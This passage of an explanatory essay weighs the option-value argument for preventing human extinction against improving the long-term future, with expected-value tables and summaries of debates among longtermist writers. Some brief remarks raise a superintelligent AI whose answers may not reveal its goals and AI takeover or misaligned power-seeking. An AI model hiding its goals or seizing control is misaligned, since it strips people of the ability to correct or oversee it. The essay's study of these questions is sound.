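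DiGiovanni develops a related objection in a 2025 sequence of essays on *unawareness*. We have not thought of many of the possible consequences of our actions, and we have only a vague idea of many others. DiGiovanni argues that we therefore have no principled way to put precise numbers on them, and that an impartial altruist should often suspend judgement about which of two actions is better. The fourth essay, *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, applies this argument to common strategies for choosing priorities, including strengthening later people's ability to do good. We cannot foresee the effects of strengthening that ability either.

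In an exchange in *All of Anthony DiGiovanni's Comments + Replies*, Vasco Grilo objected that expected values can still be compared, however uncertain they are, just as the expected masses of two objects can. The comparison is only partly helpful, because we know what makes an object heavier and can usually weigh it afterwards.

In January 2026 a commenter called "12345" defended option value in a comment on Buhler's essay. The commenter argued that we can reduce the chance of extinction without modelling everything that will ever happen. They also argued that the question of whether we should is not evenly balanced, because extinction removes every chance to correct mistakes, while survival preserves the ability to solve new problems. They added that civilisation would collapse if everyone accepted that they had no idea what to do, so people need some default, and that preserving humanity's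 capacity to solve problems is a principled one.

Buhler replied that this is still a claim about overall welfare, because preserving that capacity is good only if people eventually use it to do more good than harm. Someone could instead value the existence of humanity or its descendants for its own sake. But they would then give up the impartial concern for everyone's welfare that they started with, and they would have to explain why that was not arbitrary. Buhler prefers a different default, *bracketing*, which means setting aside the long-term effects we cannot weigh and acting on the effects we can weigh, such as less suffering among animals alive now.

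Keeping options open is a sensible default in everyday life because the person who waits usually makes the later choice too. The commenter applies this default to a case where people with unknown aims will make the later choice. Justifying it there requires a judgement about those people, which the default was supposed to avoid.

Bracketing needs a defence too. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding doubts that we are clueless about the long term, but argues that even if we are, we can still act on narrower views of which consequences count, or on virtues such as compassion. In another exchange, in *All of Magnus Vinding's Comments + Replies*, DiGiovanni asked for a non-arbitrary reason to count one set of consequences instead of a larger or smaller one, but thought bracketing was a relatively promising way to find such a reason. Bracketing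 would not make people indifferent to extinction, because we can foresee the deaths of everyone alive, but this reason to prevent extinction is unrelated to option value.

The sceptics' objection applies to pessimists as much as to optimists. Someone who cannot say whether later people would choose well usually cannot say that the future has a 60% chance of being bad either, so scepticism does not make extinction the better choice. How much it weakens the option-value argument depends on how vague our estimates have to be. If we can only say that *m* lies between 50% and 80%, the value of survival in the example lies between −10 and +20, and DiGiovanni would advise suspending judgement. If we can narrow the range to between 65% and 90%, the value of survival lies between +5 and +30, and we can prefer it to extinction without settling on a precise number.

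## What the argument implies for choosing between preventing extinction and improving the future

People usually choose whether to put their next donation or year of work into making extinction less likely or into making the future better if humanity survives. The option-value argument may support improving the future more firmly than preventing extinction.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

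Preventing an existential catastrophe that humanity would survive, such as a permanent tyranny, gives more control to people who will exist either way. Preventing extinction also gives later people a choice, but it brings about their whole future, including any harm they fail to stop.

A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* pointed out that reducing extinction risk is bad if the future is bad overall, whereas reducing the risk of an undesirable lock-in seems good however the future is likely to go. In a passage quoted in *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), Greaves and MacAskill similarly argued that if AI will lock in some lasting civilisation either way, it is worth making that civilisation better even if its existence is worse than nothing.

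We can compare the two aims using the earlier model, in which the future has a 40% chance of being worth 100 and a 60% chance of being worth −100. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction in the near term, and let *s* again be the share of the expected harm that survivors would prevent. The table shows the gain from raising the chance of survival by one percentage point, and from raising *s* by the same amount.

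| How far the argument succeeds | s | One point more survival | One point more of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | −0.20 | +0.54 |
| In part, but too little | 20% | −0.08 | +0.54 |
| In part, and enough | 50% | +0.10 | +0.54 |
| Fully | 100% | +0.40 | None possible |

If the argument fails, this pessimist has no expected-value reason to prevent extinction, but still has a reason to help survivors change course. If it succeeds in part, both aims may be worthwhile. If it succeeds fully, survivors will stop every bad future without our help, and increasing the chance of survival becomes much more valuable. An optimist who puts the chance of a good future at 60% would gain 0.20 from each percentage point added to the chance of survival, even if the argument failed.

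A percentage point of survival and a percentage point of *s* may not be equally hard to gain, and nobody has measured how hard either is to gain. When *s* is 50%, preventing extinction is the better use of effort if a point of survival is more than 5.4 times as easy to gain as a point of *s*.

Preventing lock-in also faces the critics' main objection, that future people might not want to prevent the worst suffering. Oswald-Drummond considered a version of the option-value argument in which we need only prevent lock-in soon, because future people can then coordinate to prevent that suffering. Suppose that preventing lock-in doubles the chance that people in a bad future could change it, from 40% to 80%, but only a quarter of those able to change it would be willing. Then *s* rises from 10% to 20%, which is still below the one-third needed for survival to break even. If half were willing, *s*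 would rise from 20% to 40%, which is above one-third.

### When a lock-in is worth having

Some lock-ins prevent something worse. Suppose that leaving everything open has a 20% chance of ending in a permanent regime worth −100 and an 80% chance of an outcome worth +10, for an expected value of −12. A permanent treaty that prevented the regime but locked in a slightly bad world worth −5 would be better, even though it ruled out the good outcome. A treaty that banned only the regime and left everything else open would be better still.

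A lock-in that prevents extinction is a harder case. MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe one in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. If surviving without the government is worth 100, going without it has an expected value of 99 and establishing it guarantees 95, so humanity does better to accept the risk.

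MacAskill and Assadi's example assumes a good future. For the pessimist in the model, the government's effect on later choices could matter more. If survivors would prevent half of the expected harm, survival is worth +10, so removing a 1% risk of extinction gains only 0.1. The government would cancel that gain if it lowered *s* from 50% to about 49.8%.

### How the two kinds of work help each other

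Preventing extinction and improving the future usually conflict less than this. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction, and survivors would prevent 30% of the expected harm.

| What people achieve | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.6 |
| Chance of survival rises to 90% | −1.8 |
| s rises to 50% | +8 |
| Both | +9 |

Preventing extinction makes things slightly worse by itself, but it adds 1 unit once survivors are better at stopping bad futures. A pessimist could therefore reasonably support preventing extinction as part of a larger effort that also made survival more reversible.

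MacAskill and Assadi listed several measures that would keep future options open. Governments could temporarily ban settling space or acquiring resources there. They could write treaties on space and the rights of digital minds that expire unless renewed. They could also agree to slow AGI development, and keep any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern it.

Some measures serve both aims directly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gave the examples of pausing AI development, which would allow more time to prepare for all its risks, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which would help outsiders learn of those risks. In an online debate in March 2025, the participant OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important work that served only one aim. The clearest differences were that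 shifting priority from preventing extinction to improving the future would make protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes less important and work on digital minds more important.

### A long reflection

MacAskill's proposed long reflection would make survival more reversible, but the strict controls that it would require could become a lock-in of their own.

Suppose survivors would prevent 20% of the expected harm without a long reflection and 50% after one. But the authority that enforces the reflection might refuse to give up power, in which case survivors would prevent none. Survival is worth −8 without the reflection, +10 with it if the authority steps down, and −20 if it does not. The reflection is an improvement if the chance of a permanent takeover is below 60%, but survival is better than extinction only if that chance is below a third. If reflection would raise *s* only from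 20% to 25%, it would be worth attempting only if the chance of a takeover were below 20%.

Temporary bans and treaties are less ambitious and need less power to enforce. They also protect the option for less time, since a group that wants to expand can wait for them to end. The delay helps only if people use it to learn or to agree on what should follow.

Another idea is to have AI do the reflection. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Maxime Riché asked about giving a superintelligent AI the goal of working out which goals to pursue. Tremlett doubted that people could choose such a system's values, because they do not understand current models well and a model's answers may not reveal its goals. If the attempt failed, people might lose the ability to correct the result.

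### The debate over priorities

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: someone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argued that Maxipok would be right if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or extremely good, and nothing we did could produce a future in between, but they rejected that view.

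One defence that MacAskill and Assadi considered resembles a very strong version of the option-value argument. Perhaps any civilisation that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best possible, so we would need only to get it past some threshold and later people would do the rest. They replied that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep from changing their mind. Different groups might also divide up space, and only some of them might use their share well.

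Another defence is that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. If this were true, no regime would be permanent, so people could always hope to change a bad future and there would be little point in working to prevent lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi rejected this defence too, because they think lock-in could well happen this century. They concluded that people who care about the long-term future should also try to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that occur.

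The March 2025 debate asked whether it was better at the margin to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures where we survive. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth. MacAskill explained in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* that an AI takeover would therefore not count as extinction if the AI built its own civilisation, even if every human died. Most work on AI safety would then count as improving the future. At least one participant, William Kiely, ignored the definition and answered as if the question were about humans, so people who voted the same way did not always agree.

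Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, defended improving the future in Tremlett's online discussion. Suppose extinction is 90% likely, and the best attainable future is 1,000 times as good as the one survivors would reach by default. If the default future is worth 1, the present expected value is 0.1. Preventing extinction would raise it to 1, whereas ensuring that any survivors reached the best future would raise it to 100. On these figures, preventing extinction would have to be over a hundred times as tractable to deserve priority, not ten times, as John thought.

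Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing the larger gain for ever. John admitted that the figure of 1,000 was arbitrary. The example assumes that later people will be bad at improving their future, which conflicts with the option-value argument. Suppose instead that survivors have a 10% chance of reaching the best future without our help. Survival is then worth about 101, and the present expected value is about 10. Preventing extinction would raise that to 101, and ensuring that survivors reached the best future would raise it to 100, so the two would be almost equally valuable.

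Tremlett favoured preventing extinction, partly because of moral uncertainty. The futures that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, so Tremlett was reluctant to shape the future beyond making sure that there was one. Kenneth Diao objected that this reasoning defeats itself, since it suggests that the future will be bad and not worth saving. But Tremlett was worried about people settling on a vision of the future too early, which is a reason to prevent lock-in as well as extinction.

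By May 2026, Hutchinson had noticed that longtermists, who give priority to the very long-run future, were paying less attention to extinction and more to dangers such as extreme concentrations of power. She suspected some of the reasons were social, and still found it hard to believe that many other events could have effects as lasting as extinction. MacAskill replied that there was less than a 1% chance of an event by 2100 that would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thought there was over a 50% chance of an event that would meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth's civilisation, though the chance was lower if the effect had to be predictable.

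MacAskill's 1% estimate of the risk is so low partly because he counts a civilisation of AIs, or of another species that evolved after us, as a success. If such a civilisation replaced humanity, people would lose their chance to choose again. The risk that matters for the option-value argument is therefore higher than his estimate suggests.

MacAskill also reported a survey from a summit in February 2026, where 16 people ranked areas of work by priority. They put AI-enabled concentration of human power first, risks from misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

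### Why the objection is no reason to raise extinction risk

The critics of the option-value argument do not recommend making extinction more likely. Oswald-Drummond advised putting some effort into improving the future that survivors will have. During the 2025 debate, John Salter said that the far future seemed bad on average, and Colbourn asked why someone with that view would not work to increase extinction risk. Salter answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. Michael St Jules, another participant, pointed out that a pessimist could still argue against work to prevent extinction. Making that argument, unlike causing extinction, leaves other people able to respond and correct a mistake.

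*Axiological Cluelessness* supposes that we know so little about the distant future that its possible benefits and harms cancel out in expectation. Even then, preventing extinction would save about 400 billion years of life, assuming 50 more years for each person alive today. That is a strong reason not to cause extinction, but it does not make prevention the best use of every dollar. In five of the paper's six estimates for a $250 billion programme against biological risks, saving a year of present people's lives cost more than $100. The best global health charities could do it for about $100.

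People with very different moral views can cooperate to prevent extinction. Tremlett thought that more moral frameworks recommended preventing extinction than any other way of shaping the long-term future. A group that tried to cause extinction would make enemies of almost everyone, including people who might have helped it prevent suffering. One contributor to the 2025 debate worried that even publicly discussing trade-offs between preventing extinction and other goals would put off potential allies.

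Estimates of the future's value are also too sensitive to small changes in probability to justify causing extinction. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, raising the probability of a good future from 50% to 50.1% makes the biological programme better value than the health charities on most of the estimates. But at 49.9%, the expected harm from humanity's future would outweigh the lives of everyone alive about 25 times over. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a fifth of a percentage point. If many people had the power to cause extinction, the one with the most mistaken estimate might decide for everyone.

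In an even more extreme example from MacAskill and Assadi, there is a limit to how good the future can be, which a happy civilisation in one solar system would nearly reach, but no limit to how bad it can be. Survival would then have a negative expected value if the chance of a civilisation filling all 10²² or so reachable star systems with suffering were more than about one in 10²². They treated this result as a problem for using that theory of value to defend Maxipok, and did not recommend acting on it.

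In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) came closer to arguing for extinction. In the paper's model, a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one, and the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad. Preventing extinction therefore has a large positive expected value. But many people would rather have 30 units of something for certain than a 50% chance of 100, and decision theories that allow this kind of caution give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If the extra weight is large enough, these theories recommend hastening extinction to avoid the risk of the miserable future. Pettigrew noted that many readers would take this as a reason to reject the theory of value or the consequentialist ethics behind it, and took no position on what to conclude.

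Pettigrew's argument is weaker if people could end a miserable future. Suppose someone counts harm one and a half times as heavily as benefit in the model with a 60% chance of a bad future. Survivors must then prevent about 56% of the expected harm for survival to break even, instead of the 33% required when harm and benefit count equally. This person also gains more from making survival reversible, because reversibility reduces the harm that they count more heavily.

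Most of the other reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on later people choosing well. Someone may value humanity as a shared project, or expect a replacement civilisation to be worse. People also want to live. John thought that improving the future was worth far more than preventing extinction, but he spent more resources on preventing extinction, partly because he did not want to die young.
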